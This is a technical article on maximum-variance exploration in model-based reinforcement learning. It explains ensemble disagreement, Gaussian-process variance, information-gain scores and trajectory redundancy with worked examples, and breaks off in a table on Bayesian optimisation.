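# Maximum-variance exploration: collecting data where a learned dynamics model is least certain

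## What it means to explore where a learned model is least certain

Maximum-variance exploration is a way of collecting data for a machine, called an agent, that learns a model to predict the effects of its actions. The agent works out which actions would take it to places where the model's predictions are least certain, goes there, and retrains the model on what it observes. The agent measures this uncertainty as variance, most commonly by training several copies of the model and computing how widely their predictions spread.

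The method belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn by acting, and has several names. *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* (Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta, 2019) uses "exploration via disagreement". *Model-Based Active Exploration* (Shyam, Jaśkowski and Gomez, 2018) and *Optimistic Active Exploration of Dynamical Systems* (Sukhija, Treven and colleagues, 2023) use "active exploration", and *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2025) uses "planning-to-explore". The algorithms differ in how they score uncertainty and how they plan, but most run a version of the same loop.

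### Models, policies and planners

Take a rigid pendulum with a motor at its pivot. Its state is a pair of numbers, the angle and the speed of rotation. The agent's action is the torque that the motor applies for the next fraction of a second. A policy is a rule that gives the torque for each state, and a trajectory is the sequence of states and torques that results when the agent acts for a while. Nobody has told the agent how strong the motor is, how heavy the pendulum is or how much friction there is in the pivot. In the notation of Sukhija and colleagues, the next state is

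$$x_{k+1} = f^*(x_k, u_k) + w_k,$$

where $x_k$ is the current state, $u_k$ the action, $w_k$ a random disturbance and $f^*$ the true dynamics, which the agent does not have.

A dynamics model is a learned substitute for $f^*$ that predicts the next state from a state and a torque. The agent can feed each prediction back into the model with another torque to simulate a whole swing without running the motor.

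Given a reward function, such as one point for every moment the pendulum spends near upright, a planner simulates many torque sequences with the model and keeps the one with the highest total reward. Errors accumulate at each simulated step, so a long simulation drifts away from what the real pendulum will do. Model-predictive control (MPC) limits this drift by planning a short sequence, executing only the first action, and planning again from the state the pendulum actually reaches.

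The pendulum's dynamics don't depend on the task, so a model that is accurate everywhere will serve for swinging up, hanging still or spinning at a steady rate, with no new data for each. Sukhija and colleagues point out that agents that learn a model while pursuing a single reward tend to gather data where that reward is high, and the model generalises badly elsewhere. Planning makes this worse because the planner searches for whatever the model scores highly, errors included. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a policy can find and exploit a model's blind spots. If the pendulum's model wrongly predicts that the motor can lift the weight straight to the top, the planner will pick that plan.

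### Why random actions leave gaps

Random torques are the easiest way to collect data, but they may never bring the pendulum upright if the motor is too weak to lift it directly. The motor then has to rock the pendulum, pushing with the swing several times in a row. Random torques push against the swing about as often as with it, and friction removes some of the energy they add, so the pendulum jitters near its lowest point. After an hour, the agent has thousands of nearly identical records from the bottom and perhaps none from the upright position, where gravity pulls the pendulum away from the vertical instead of back towards it. The model therefore has to extrapolate to make predictions near the top.

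Random actions are generally a slow way to explore. Shyam and colleagues use a row of states where the agent starts near the left end and can step left or right. Its chance of reaching the far right by random steps falls exponentially with the length of the row, because getting there takes a long run of correct choices. On a simulated pendulum, Sukhija and colleagues tracked the model's uncertainty over a sample of reachable states and actions as data came in. Uncertainty fell more slowly with random actions than with any of the methods that planned their exploration. Random data can be good enough when the useful states lie close to the start. Shyam and colleagues found that it was enough for a simulated two-legged "cheetah" to learn to run, but not to flip.

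### The data-collection loop

The alternative is to let the model's own gaps direct the search.

1. The agent acts at random for a few episodes, an episode being a set number of steps followed by a reset. It records each state, the action it took and the state that followed.
2. It trains a model that gives a measure of uncertainty along with each prediction. This is usually an ensemble (several models trained on the same task) or a Gaussian process.
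3. The planner searches for the actions whose simulated trajectory passes through the most uncertainty in total.
4. The agent carries out the plan on the real system.
5. It adds the new records to the old ones and retrains.
6. It repeats steps 3 to 5 until the budget of time or computation runs out.

For the pendulum, the first random episodes yield an ensemble whose members make similar predictions about small swings and different predictions about wide ones. A plan that pushes twice with the swing produces a wider swing, so it scores higher than a plan that jitters. The agent executes it and reaches, say, 40 degrees. After retraining, the members' predictions are similar up to about 40 degrees, so the next plan has to swing the pendulum further to score well. The agent swings higher because data are missing there, even though it gets no reward for height. Shyam and colleagues observed this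 behavior with a simulated car in a valley. In its first planned episode, the car drove back and forth up the two slopes until it had enough speed to reach the top, with no external reward.

Algorithms differ in how often they replan. Shyam and colleagues describe one that computes a new exploration policy at every step, although in practice they update the models and the policy at fixed intervals to save computation. Sukhija and colleagues choose one policy per episode. Both methods score states only by uncertainty, so a state that would break the machine can score as high as a harmless one.

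After exploration ends, someone supplies a reward function, and the planner maximises that instead, using the same learned model. Sukhija and colleagues tested their pendulum models on two opposite tasks, swinging the pendulum up and keeping it down, neither of which had played any part in the data collection. *Learning Soft Robotic Dynamics with Active Exploration* (2025) follows the same order for soft robots, and *InDRiVE* (2025) applies reward-free data collection to autonomous driving. Because an explorer receives no task reward while it collects data, one can judge it only by how well the model performs afterwards.

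Other agents explore and pursue a task at the same time by adding an exploration bonus to the task reward. Caron and colleagues write the sum as $r = r^e + \eta\, r^i$, where $r^e$ is the task reward, $r^i$ is an intrinsic reward that the agent computes, and $\eta$ sets the weight of the bonus. They note that a bonus that never fades can keep the final policy from being the best one for the task. An agent that explores in a separate phase avoids this because it drops the bonus before the task begins.

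### Where the estimate of uncertainty comes from

An ensemble would be useless if its members were identical. Pathak and colleagues, who use five neural networks, make them differ in two ways. Each network starts from different random weights. Each also trains on its own sample of the data, drawn at random with replacement, so that some records appear twice in a given sample and others not at all. Where records are plentiful, training forces all five networks to nearly the same answer. Where there are none, nothing constrains them, and each gives an answer that depends on where it started and which records it happened to get. The disagreement at state $s$ and action $a$ is the average squared distance of the $M$ predictions from their mean:

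$$u(s,a) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big\|f_m(s,a)-\mu(s,a)\big\|^2, \qquad \mu(s,a)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} f_m(s,a).$$

In a hypothetical example, five networks might predict next speeds of 0.98, 0.99, 1.00, 1.01 and 1.02 near the bottom, a variance of 0.0002. Near the top, they might predict −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.0 and 2.0, a variance of 1.46. A planner that maximizes the sum of these variances along a trajectory will take even a long route to reach the top.

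A Gaussian process (GP) produces its variance from a formula, with no committee. It relies on a kernel, a function $k$ that measures how similar two inputs are. Write $z$ for a state and action taken together. After $n$ episodes the variance at $z$ is

$$\sigma_n^2(z) = k(z,z) - k_n(z)^\top (K_n+\sigma^2 I)^{-1} k_n(z).$$

Here $k_n(z)$ lists the similarity of $z$ to each recorded input, $K_n$ holds the similarities of the recorded inputs to one another, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. The first term is the uncertainty before any data are collected, and the second is how much the data reduce it. If $z$ is unlike every recorded input, $k_n(z)$ is close to zero and nearly all of the original uncertainty remains. The formula does not include the observed outcomes, so for a fixed kernel the data affect the variance only through the recorded inputs. Sukhija and colleagues used GPs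 for the pendulum and ensembles for their larger systems.

Both estimates try to measure epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data and which more data can remove, while excluding aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the environment and remains however much data is collected. Suppose the motor's gear slips at random whenever the pendulum passes the horizontal. After the first few passes, the networks disagree. After several hundred, each has learned the average of the slipping and non-slipping outcomes, so they agree, even though none can predict the outcome of the next pass. The planner then stops favoring that region. Pathak and colleagues give this as the reason noise does not trap their agent. An agent that sought out prediction errors would stay at the horizontal indefinitely, because its errors there would never shrink.

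Disagreement tracks the model's actual error fairly well near the data and poorly far from them. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) compares the two in world models, which are dynamics models that predict in a compact learned representation of the observations. The correlation between disagreement and error was 0.678 in the region that a task policy visits, but only 0.027 in the region that random actions reach. *Beyond Conservatism* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Close to expert demonstrations, more disagreement generally meant more error, but the relation weakened and became irregular further out. The paper recommends using disagreement to rank candidate data and does not require it to estimate the size of the error at each point.

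This is awkward for a method meant to explore beyond its existing data. If the networks disagree about a region where their mean prediction happens to be good, the agent makes an unnecessary visit, and retraining on the new data resolves the disagreement. It is worse for the networks to agree on a wrong prediction, because later plans will not target that region and the error can remain until it affects a task.

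### Active and reactive exploration

Many exploring agents use surprise instead. The agent acts, compares the model's prediction with what happened, and receives an intrinsic reward equal to the size of the error, $\|f(s,a)-s'\|$. Because this reward depends on the observed next state $s'$, the agent can compute it only after acting. Disagreement doesn't depend on $s'$, so an agent can evaluate it for any state and action, including ones it has never tried.

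Shyam and colleagues call the first approach reactive and contrast it with active exploration. A reactive agent finds something new by accident, and its policy then changes to return to it. Once it is no longer new, the agent has to unlearn the habit, a waste they call over-commitment. With the pendulum, a reactive agent has to chance upon a sequence of torques that swings the pendulum unusually high before it has any incentive to swing it high again. An active agent can find that sequence in simulation.

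An agent can use disagreement to explore and still be reactive rather than active. In the standard version of Pathak and colleagues' method, the agent computes disagreement for the transitions it has experienced, and an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm then makes the high-scoring actions more likely. Shyam and colleagues built a similar baseline that used their own disagreement score but did not plan in the model, and they classed it as reactive. Pathak and colleagues also have a version that is closer to planning. Their score is a differentiable function of the action, so they can adjust the policy directly towards more disagreement without waiting for an outcome, though they showed this only over short horizons.

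Planning takes more computation, as Shyam and colleagues acknowledge. It also relies on the learned model to reach the situations where that same model is uncertain.

### Origins

Statisticians had the central idea long before learning agents existed. In *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment* (1956), Dennis Lindley proposed valuing an experiment by how much it reduces uncertainty about an unknown quantity, a measure now called information gain. He had in mind experiments whose purpose is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world". The measure was adopted in optimal experimental design, the branch of statistics that chooses measurements for how informative they will be, and was still widely used when Ebrahimi, Soofi and Soyer examined it in *On the Sample Information About Parameter and Prediction* (2010). Most of that work assumes that the experimenter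 can take any measurement next and that measuring doesn't change the world. Neither assumption holds for the pendulum, which the agent has to swing to the top before it can take a measurement there.

Agents designed to seek new data appeared around 1990. Jürgen Schmidhuber first proposed rewarding a controller whenever its world model made a wrong prediction. In *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, Schmidhuber (1991) pointed out that in a partly random environment, this reward leads the controller to concentrate on whatever is inherently unpredictable. He proposed rewarding improvement in the model instead. A second network estimates how reliable the model's predictions are, and the agent's reward is the change in that estimate. In an artificial environment with 100 states and partly random reactions, the model's error on the predictable reactions fell up to ten times faster than under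 random search.

The committee came from a different problem, choosing which examples to have labelled. *Query by Committee* (Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky, 1992) trains several learners on the same data and next asks about an input on which they split evenly. In the simplest case, the learner has to locate a hidden number between 0 and 1 by naming other numbers and being told "higher" or "lower". If it names numbers at random, more and more of them fall where the answer is already certain, and the error shrinks only as an inverse power of the number of questions. The committee always picks a number from the interval still in doubt, which makes the error shrink exponentially. The analysis assumes that the answers are truthful and that the learners can represent the rule exactly, and for most robots these assumptions don't both hold.

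In 1995 Jan Storck, Sepp Hochreiter and Schmidhuber brought Lindley's measure into reinforcement learning by using information gain as the agent's reward. According to *Computational Curiosity (A Book Draft)* (2015), such a reward is low where the agent has already learned what there is to learn and where there is nothing to learn.

Sun, Gomez and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Planning to Be Surprised*, worked out that the best possible explorer has to weigh the information it expects from its next action against the information it could collect later from wherever that action leads. The computation needed to do this exactly grows exponentially with the number of steps ahead, so they approximate it. At each step, the agent treats its current model as true, solves the planning problem with expected information gain as the reward, takes one action, updates the model and solves again.

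The experiment used a world of 60 states, with two clusters of five joined by a corridor of 50. Transitions were random within each cluster and deterministic in the corridor. An agent choosing at random had trouble getting through the corridor. A reactive learner, rewarded for information after each step, never left the first cluster. After a few attempts, it had learned all there was to learn about the first step into the corridor, so it valued that step less than another jump within the cluster. The planning agent travelled back and forth between the clusters and gathered information fastest, especially early on. An agent that looked only one step ahead also crossed the corridor, but learned more slowly. These results come from one typical run of 4,000 steps, in a world small enough for the agent to keep its whole model in a table of counts.

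## Mathematical argument: why disagreement between predictions measures information

A short calculation connects Lindley's information gain, which measures what the agent learns about the dynamics, to an ensemble's disagreement about the next state. It also shows that a planner that adds up variances goes wrong when some places are noisier than others or when a trajectory keeps passing through similar states.

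### From information gain to disagreement

Let $w$ be the unknown dynamics. Before acting, the agent has a belief $p(w)$, which assigns a probability to every version of the dynamics it considers possible. It takes action $a$ in state $s$, observes the next state $s'$ and revises its belief to $p(w \mid s,a,s')$. Shyam and colleagues measure what the agent learned by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two beliefs, which is the average of $\ln\big(p(w \mid s,a,s')/p(w)\big)$ under the new belief. The divergence is zero if the observation leaves the belief unchanged.

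The agent doesn't know $s'$ in advance, so it averages over the next states it expects:

$$I(s,a)=\int p(s' \mid s,a)\int p(w \mid s,a,s')\,\ln\frac{p(w \mid s,a,s')}{p(w)}\,dw\,ds'.$$

In this form the calculation is expensive, because the agent would have to imagine each outcome, retrain on it and compare the result with what it believed before. Bayes' rule removes the need. Choosing an action reveals nothing about the dynamics until the outcome arrives, so $p(w \mid s,a)=p(w)$, and therefore

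$$\frac{p(w \mid s,a,s')}{p(w)}=\frac{p(s' \mid s,a,w)}{p(s' \mid s,a)}.$$

Substituting this and splitting the logarithm gives

$$I(s,a)=H\big[p(s' \mid s,a)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{w}\,H\big[p(s' \mid s,a,w)\big].$$

Here $H$ is entropy, the average of $-\ln p$, which is large for a spread-out distribution and small for a concentrated one. The first term is the entropy of the next state as the agent now predicts it. The second is the average entropy that would remain if the agent knew the true dynamics. *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues, 2020) identifies the first term with total uncertainty and the second with aleatoric uncertainty, so the difference is epistemic uncertainty. The agent can compute both terms from its current model's predictions.

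Suppose a ball can roll left or right and the agent has two equally credible models of it. If both models predict a 50% chance of each direction, the averaged prediction has an entropy of $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats (a nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits). Each model's prediction has the same entropy, so the agent expects to gain no information from watching a roll, even though it can't predict the direction. Now suppose one model predicts a 100% chance of left and the other a 100% chance of right. The averaged prediction is still 50–50, but each model's prediction has zero entropy, so watching one roll gains 0.69 nats, exactly enough to identify the correct model.

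### Gaussian noise and a worked example

Suppose next that the state is a single number, that the true outcome is $f(s,a)$ plus Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and that the agent's uncertainty about $f(s,a)$ is itself Gaussian with variance $v$. A Gaussian of variance $V$ has entropy $\tfrac12\ln(2\pi e V)$. The predicted next state has variance $v+\sigma^2$, and with the dynamics known only $\sigma^2$ would remain, so

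$$I=\tfrac12\ln\big(2\pi e(v+\sigma^2)\big)-\tfrac12\ln\big(2\pi e\,\sigma^2\big)=\tfrac12\ln\!\Big(1+\frac{v}{\sigma^2}\Big).$$

When a model predicts each dimension of the state independently, the gains add across dimensions. *Safe Active Dynamics Learning and Control* (2020) derives the same expression for a model that is linear in a set of features $\phi$, where the ratio $v/\sigma^2$ is $\phi^\top\Lambda^{-1}\phi$ and $\Lambda$ is a precision matrix that grows as data come in.

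The information gain also equals half the logarithm of the factor by which one observation shrinks the variance $v$. For example, an observation that halves $v$ provides about 0.35 nats.

Take an agent with five models and two possible actions. For action A, the models predict 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0. For action B, they predict 0.2, 1.8, 1.0, 0.4 and 1.6. Both sets average 1.0. Dividing the summed squared deviations by four, one less than the number of models, gives a variance of 0.005 for A and 0.5 for B. With a noise variance of 0.1, the gains are

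$$I_A=\tfrac12\ln(1.05)\approx 0.024,\qquad I_B=\tfrac12\ln(6)\approx 0.90 \text{ nats}.$$

Trying B once would cut the agent's variance about B to a sixth of its current value, while trying A once would hardly change what it knows about A.

If B's outcome were much noisier, with a noise variance of 5, its gain would fall to $\tfrac12\ln(1.1)\approx 0.048$ nats, even though the five predictions and their variance are unchanged. The agent would then have to repeat the action 90 times to reduce the variance of B's predictions from 0.5 to 0.05, compared with twice at the lower noise level.

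B is still more informative than A in that case, but only by a factor of two, even though the raw variances differ by a factor of 100. Once B's noise variance passes 10, A becomes more informative, and a planner that compares raw variances picks the wrong action. This error cannot occur if the noise is equal everywhere and there is only a single number to predict.

When the model predicts several numbers, the logarithm can change the ranking of actions even if the noise is equal. Suppose the noise variance is 1, and one action has variances of 4 and 0 in two state dimensions while another has 1.5 in each. The first action has the larger total variance (4 versus 3), but the second has the larger information gain (0.92 versus 0.80 nats), because each further unit of variance in the same dimension adds a little less to the logarithm.

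Sukhija and colleagues proved that under equal noise, the summed variance and the summed logarithm are each at most a constant multiple of the other. If no variance exceeds 0.5 and the noise variance is 0.1, the ratio of the two scores varies by a factor of at most 2.8. Their agent performed about as well with either score. They prefer the logarithm because it extends naturally to uneven noise. In a simulation with no noise, the logarithmic score requires dividing by zero, which makes every uncertain action infinitely informative. For a noise-free robot arm, they used $\ln(\epsilon^2+v)$ instead, where $\epsilon$ is a small constant.

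### Variance, Jensen–Shannon and Jensen–Rényi scores

An ensemble's belief is a handful of models, usually with equal weight, rather than a Gaussian. The predicted next state is therefore a mixture of the models' predictions. Commonly used scores differ in how they handle the entropy of that mixture.

Where the states are discrete, nothing needs approximating beyond the belief itself. Shyam and colleagues average the members' probabilities for each next state, take the entropy of the average, and subtract the average of the members' entropies:

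$$I(s,a)\approx H\!\Big(\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}p_m\Big)-\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}H(p_m).$$

This is the Jensen–Shannon divergence of the $M$ predictions, the same calculation as in the rolling ball example. The calculation assumes that the members represent the plausible versions of the dynamics and fit the data equally well. It also requires each member to output a probability for every possible next state. In a test on a row of discrete states, Shyam and colleagues used three networks that differed only in their random starting weights, and found that this gave enough diversity.

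For continuous states, Sekar and colleagues train each member by squared error, which amounts to predicting a Gaussian with a fixed variance. The second term of the information gain is then the same for every action, so maximising the gain means maximising the entropy of the mixture of these Gaussians. That entropy has no closed formula, but the mixture is most spread out when the members' means are far apart, so they use the variance of the means as the score. This is a heuristic, since the variance increases with the spread of the means but does not equal the entropy.

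Sekar and colleagues note that one can use a fixed variance where the noise is uneven, and that the score then measures information about the mean prediction. But action B then scores the same at both noise levels, even though the agent needs 45 times as many observations at one level as at the other.

Shyam and colleagues keep the noise in the score by changing the definition of entropy. The quadratic Rényi entropy, $-\ln\int p(x)^2dx$, has a closed formula for a mixture of Gaussians. Putting it in place of the ordinary entropy gives the Jensen–Rényi divergence. For a single number, and with the same noise variance $\sigma^2$ in every member, their formula reduces to

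$$-\ln\!\Big[\frac{1}{M^2}\sum_{i,j}\exp\!\Big(-\frac{(\mu_i-\mu_j)^2}{4\sigma^2}\Big)\Big],$$

where $\mu_i$ is the mean prediction of member $i$. Each pair of members adds little to the sum if its predictions are far apart relative to the noise, which makes the score high. The general version allows each member its own noise variance and covers several dimensions. It assumes that the members' predictions are Gaussian and that they have learned the noise correctly.

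Applied to the example, the scores are:

| Score | A, noise 0.1 | B, noise 0.1 | B, noise 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of means | 0.005 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $\tfrac12\ln(1+v/\sigma^2)$ | 0.024 | 0.90 | 0.048 |
| Jensen–Rényi divergence | 0.020 | 0.81 | 0.039 |

Most of the gap between the last two rows comes from dividing by four instead of five in the variance. The two scores differ much more when the disagreement is very large. If action B's predictions were ten times as large, the variance would rise from 0.5 to 50 and the logarithmic score from 0.90 to 3.1 nats, but the Jensen–Rényi divergence would rise only to 1.61, which is $\ln 5$. With five equally likely models, the agent can learn only which of the five is right, and that is at most $\ln 5$ nats of information. The Jensen–Shannon divergence has the same upper limit. A planner that uses either divergence hardly distinguishes between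 large disagreements and very large ones, whereas one that uses the variance can devote its whole plan to a few extreme predictions.

Learned noise estimates also cause problems. Shyam and colleagues point out that the members' means and variances converge at different rates, so in a deterministic environment the agent could waste effort on making the members agree about tiny variances. They replace each member's variance $\Sigma_i$ with $\Sigma_U-\lambda(\Sigma_U-\Sigma_i)$, where $\Sigma_U$ is a fixed upper limit. At $\lambda=1$ the learned variances are used unchanged, and at $\lambda=0$ only the means affect the score. They set $\lambda$ to 0.1 in all their continuous experiments, which gave the fixed limit a weight of 0.9. In practice, their score was therefore much closer to the variance of the means than the derivation suggests.

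None of these scores can detect a mistake that all the members share.

### Redundancy along a trajectory

The argument so far concerns one action, but a planner has to score a whole trajectory, usually by adding up the scores of its steps. This counts some information twice. The pendulum moves only slightly between steps, so its dynamics at neighboring steps are similar, and an observation at one step provides some of the same information as an observation at the next.

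Suppose the model's predictions at two states each have variance 1, their correlation is 0.9, and the noise variance is 0.1. Visiting either state alone yields $\tfrac12\ln 11\approx 1.20$ nats of information, so the summed score for visiting both is 2.40. But the first observation reduces the variance at the second state from 1 to $1-0.9^2/1.1\approx 0.26$. The second visit then yields only 0.65 nats, for a total of 1.84.

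The overestimate can change which trajectory a planner picks because it differs between trajectories. Suppose another trajectory visits two unrelated states, each with a variance of 0.7. It yields 2.08 nats with no redundancy, more than the first trajectory's 1.84. A planner that sums the gains still picks the first trajectory (2.40 versus 2.08), as does one that sums the variances (2 versus 1.4).

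The error grows with the length of the plan. Twenty observations of one state with variance 1 yield $\tfrac12\ln 201\approx 2.65$ nats, but adding up the gain from each observation taken alone gives 24. If the agent can stay at the most uncertain state within reach, a planner that sums scores will rate staying there above a tour of twenty slightly less uncertain states. Shyam and colleagues observed a mild form of this with a derivation that ignores how early observations change the value of later ones. In an environment of discrete states arranged in a row, their agent planned to loop between pairs of uncertain states instead of visiting many different ones.

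Retraining limits the damage, but how soon it happens depends on the algorithm. In *Actively Learning Gaussian Process Dynamics* (2019), Buisson-Fenet, Solowjow and Trimpe maximise a sum of entropies over a plan of 10 to 15 steps, and acknowledge that the sum is only an upper bound on the information the trajectory yields. One version of their method updates the model after every step, and another, which needs less computation, updates it after each complete plan. Sukhija and colleagues update theirs once per episode, so an agent can collect a lot of repetitive data between updates. An episode lasts 200 steps for the pendulum when the model is an ensemble, and 1,000 for the simulated cheetah.

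Designers of sensor networks have an easier problem. They can place one sensor where the model is most uncertain, update the variance, and repeat, which avoids counting the same information twice. Information gain has diminishing returns (it is "submodular"), meaning that a new sensor never adds more information to a set of sensors than to any subset of it. Buisson-Fenet and colleagues explain that this guarantees the step-by-step method at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of the information from the best possible placement.

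The guarantee doesn't apply to an agent that has to travel. The states it can reach change as it moves, it may miss its target because its model is wrong, and it collects data along the way, which the sensor problem doesn't account for. The planner therefore has to evaluate the whole trajectory.

### The log-determinant correction and its cost

A Gaussian process supplies what this requires. Besides a variance for each prediction, it gives the covariance between any two. Write $K$ for the matrix of covariances among the $L$ steps of a plan, given the data so far. The information from the whole trajectory about one dimension of the dynamics is

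$$I=\tfrac12\ln\det\!\big(\mathbf{1}+\sigma^{-2}K\big),$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is the identity matrix. For the two correlated states, the matrix in brackets has 11 in both diagonal positions and 9 in the others. Its determinant is $121-81=40$, and $\tfrac12\ln 40\approx 1.84$, as before. Summing the separate gains amounts to using the product of the diagonal entries, 121, in place of the determinant.

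By Hadamard's inequality, the determinant of such a matrix never exceeds the product of its diagonal entries, so the sum is an upper bound, and it is exact if the predictions are uncorrelated. To derive their objective, Sukhija and colleagues first bound the entropy of the predictions by that of a Gaussian with the same covariance, which has the largest entropy possible for that covariance. They then apply Hadamard's inequality to obtain the sum over steps. The bound is enough to prove that learning eventually finishes, because the true gain must vanish when the bound does. It is less suited to choosing between trajectories, because the gap between the bound and the true gain varies between them.

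*Safe Active Dynamics Learning and Control* also uses the sum, acknowledging that it isn't the true gain but reporting that it is sufficient to guide exploration. *Safe Active Learning for Time-Series Modeling with Gaussian Processes* (2024) chooses the trajectory by directly maximizing the determinant of its predictive covariance.

Mehta, Char and colleagues (2022), in *Exploration via Planning for Information about the Optimal Trajectory*, break down the cost of this kind of calculation. With $N$ recorded transitions, factorising the matrix of similarities takes on the order of $N^3$ operations, once per round of planning. Each candidate plan then needs about $LN^2$ operations for its covariances and $L^3$ for its determinant. For $p$ candidate plans, the total is of the order

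$$N^3+p\,(LN^2+L^3).$$

A planner that sums variances from a Gaussian process needs the same factorisation and much the same work for each step. Computing the determinant adds little work as long as the plan is short compared with the data, and Mehta and colleagues plan only 5 to 20 steps ahead. Their algorithm takes more computation because it measures information about the best trajectory for a given task, so it repeats the calculation for 15 sampled guesses at that trajectory. A round of planning took 40 seconds on a simulated pendulum, including 24 seconds to sample the guesses, and 425 seconds on a simulated robot arm.

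A greater obstacle is that the determinant can't be split into a reward for each step. How much a state contributes depends on the other states in the plan, but standard reinforcement-learning algorithms need a separate reward for each state and action. Mehta and colleagues avoid this problem by generating complete action sequences and scoring each as a whole. With an ensemble, one can estimate the covariances from the members' predictions along a plan, but with five members the estimate has at most four independent directions of uncertainty, however long the plan is.

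Mehta and colleagues also compared joint and summed scores using the same model and planner. To solve a pendulum task, the agent needed a median of 21 observations with the joint score and 36 with the summed score. On a simulated robot arm, it needed 251 with the joint score and had not solved the task after 400 with the summed score. The medians were 201 and more than 500 on a plasma-control problem with ten state dimensions, and 131 and 141 on a cart-and-pole task. Each median comes from five runs, and the scores measure information about one task's best trajectory. The results still suggest that double counting can make an agent need considerably more data, though the amount varies widely between problems.

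Even after correcting for redundancy, measurements that yield the same amount of information can improve accuracy by different amounts. For example, three points in a row might each have variance 1, with a correlation of 0.7 between the middle point and either end, and 0.3 between the two ends. With a noise variance of 0.1, measuring any one of the points yields 1.20 nats of information. But measuring the middle leaves a total variance of 1.20 across the three points, while measuring an end leaves 1.56.

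*Active Learning of Flows from Curve Observations using Gaussian Processes* (2026) objects that, with a common family of kernels, methods that steer toward high uncertainty tend to measure at the edges of the domain. A point at the edge has neighbors on only one side, so its variance stays high and a measurement there improves fewer predictions elsewhere. The paper's two methods instead plan trajectories that minimize the remaining variance across the entire state space.

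### Directed information

Each formula above assumes a particular kind of model, and researchers have usually derived a new formula for each kind. *Generalized Information Gathering Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (Palafox, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts from a more general quantity. Its agent knows the form of the dynamics but not the parameters, such as a pendulum's damping and moment of inertia. The agent may observe the state only indirectly, and it can update its belief about the parameters by any method. The paper assumes only that the next state depends on the current state, the action and the parameters, plus noise.

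They replace ordinary mutual information with directed information, a measure due to the information theorist James Massey. Mutual information between a whole sequence of beliefs and a whole sequence of observations ignores the order of events, although a later belief cannot influence an earlier observation. Directed information uses only the history available at each step. For a plan of $T$ steps from time $t$, with observations $o_i$, actions $a_i$ and beliefs $b_i$, it is

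$$\sum_{i=t}^{t+T-1}\Big[H(o_{i+1}\mid o_{t:i},a_{t:i})-H(o_{i+1}\mid o_i,a_i,b_i)\Big].$$

As in the one-step formula, each term is a total entropy minus the entropy that remains once the parameters are known. But the total entropy is now conditioned on everything the agent expects to have observed by then. The same kind of conditioning reduced the figure for the second of the two correlated states from 1.20 nats to 0.65.

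Palafox and colleagues prove that the usual mutual-information objective follows from theirs under four assumptions:

1. The agent observes the state directly.
2. Its belief about the parameters is Gaussian.
3. The belief stays fixed for the length of the plan.
4. The predicted next state is approximately linear in the parameters near the current estimate.

The sum then becomes

$$\frac12\sum_{i=t}^{t+T-1}\ln\frac{\det\big(F_i\Sigma F_i^\top+P\big)}{\det P},$$

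where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the belief, $F_i$ measures how strongly the parameters affect the predicted next state, and $P$ is the covariance of the noise. With a one-dimensional state, $F_i\Sigma F_i^\top$ is the variance $v$ and $P$ is $\sigma^2$, so every term is $\tfrac12\ln(1+v/\sigma^2)$ again. The theorem traces the double counting to the third assumption. An agent that plans as though its belief will not change assigns full value to the same discovery each time its plan arrives at it. The determinants inside this sum don't help, because each one combines the dimensions of a single state and not the steps of a trajectory.

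Palafox and colleagues also connect the objective to the extended Kalman filter, a standard method for updating a Gaussian belief after each observation. They show that if the predicted state is more sensitive to an action, that action raises both the planning score and the precision of the filter's estimate. For a single step with fixed parameters, each term of the sum exactly equals half the increase in the log determinant of the filter's precision matrix.

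The four simulated experiments used a vehicle moving in a plane, a damped pendulum, and two pursuit games in which the agent had to learn its pursuer's strategy. In all four, giving more weight to information reduced the error in the estimated parameters and improved predictions on new data. The agent's model always had the correct form, with only the parameters unknown. The experiments also all used the special case with a fixed belief, replanning after every observation, so they don't test whether planning with a changing belief would help enough to justify the extra computation.

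## Mathematical argument: the relation to Bayesian optimisation

Bayesian optimisation searches for the highest value of a function that takes a lot of time or resources to evaluate. It uses the same Gaussian-process variance as a maximum-variance explorer, and one of its standard rules for choosing where to measure becomes maximum-variance sampling when one parameter grows large. Its theory also bounds the information that any set of measurements can provide. However, the theory assumes that the experimenter can measure anywhere, so much of it does not hold for an agent that has to travel to each measurement.

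### Choosing the next measurement

Suppose an engineer wants a walking robot to go as fast as possible and can adjust a few numbers that define its gait. Each trial takes several minutes, and the same gait gives a slightly different speed each time. The unknown function $f$ turns the settings $x$ into a speed. There are too many combinations to try them all, so the engineer fits a GP to the trials so far and uses it to choose the next one. After $n$ trials with results $y_n$, the GP's variance $\sigma_n^2(x)$ follows from the formula already given for the pendulum, and its predicted mean is

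$$\mu_n(x)=k_n(x)^\top(K_n+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}y_n.$$

The symbols mean the same as in the variance formula, with gait settings in place of states and actions. Suppose the initial variance is 1 everywhere, the noise variance is 0.1, and there has been one trial, whose settings have a similarity of 0.9 to $x$. The predicted mean at $x$ is then 0.82 times the result of that trial.

An acquisition function turns the mean and variance into a score for each candidate, and the engineer tries the candidate with the highest score. Scoring by the mean alone is risky. As Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, point out, it tends to get stuck at a minor peak, because nothing prompts a trial elsewhere. They analyse the upper-confidence-bound rule, known as GP-UCB, which adds a multiple of the standard deviation:

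$$x_{n+1}=\arg\max_x\;\mu_n(x)+\beta\,\sigma_n(x).$$

(They write the multiplier as $\sqrt{\beta_t}$ and let it rise slowly as data accumulate.) A candidate can score well because the model predicts a high value there or because the model knows little about it. Here is how the choice among three hypothetical gaits depends on $\beta$, with speeds in centimetres per second:

| Gait | Predicted speed | Standard deviation | Score, β = 1 | Score, β = 2 | Score, β = 4 |
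|---|---|---|---|---|---|
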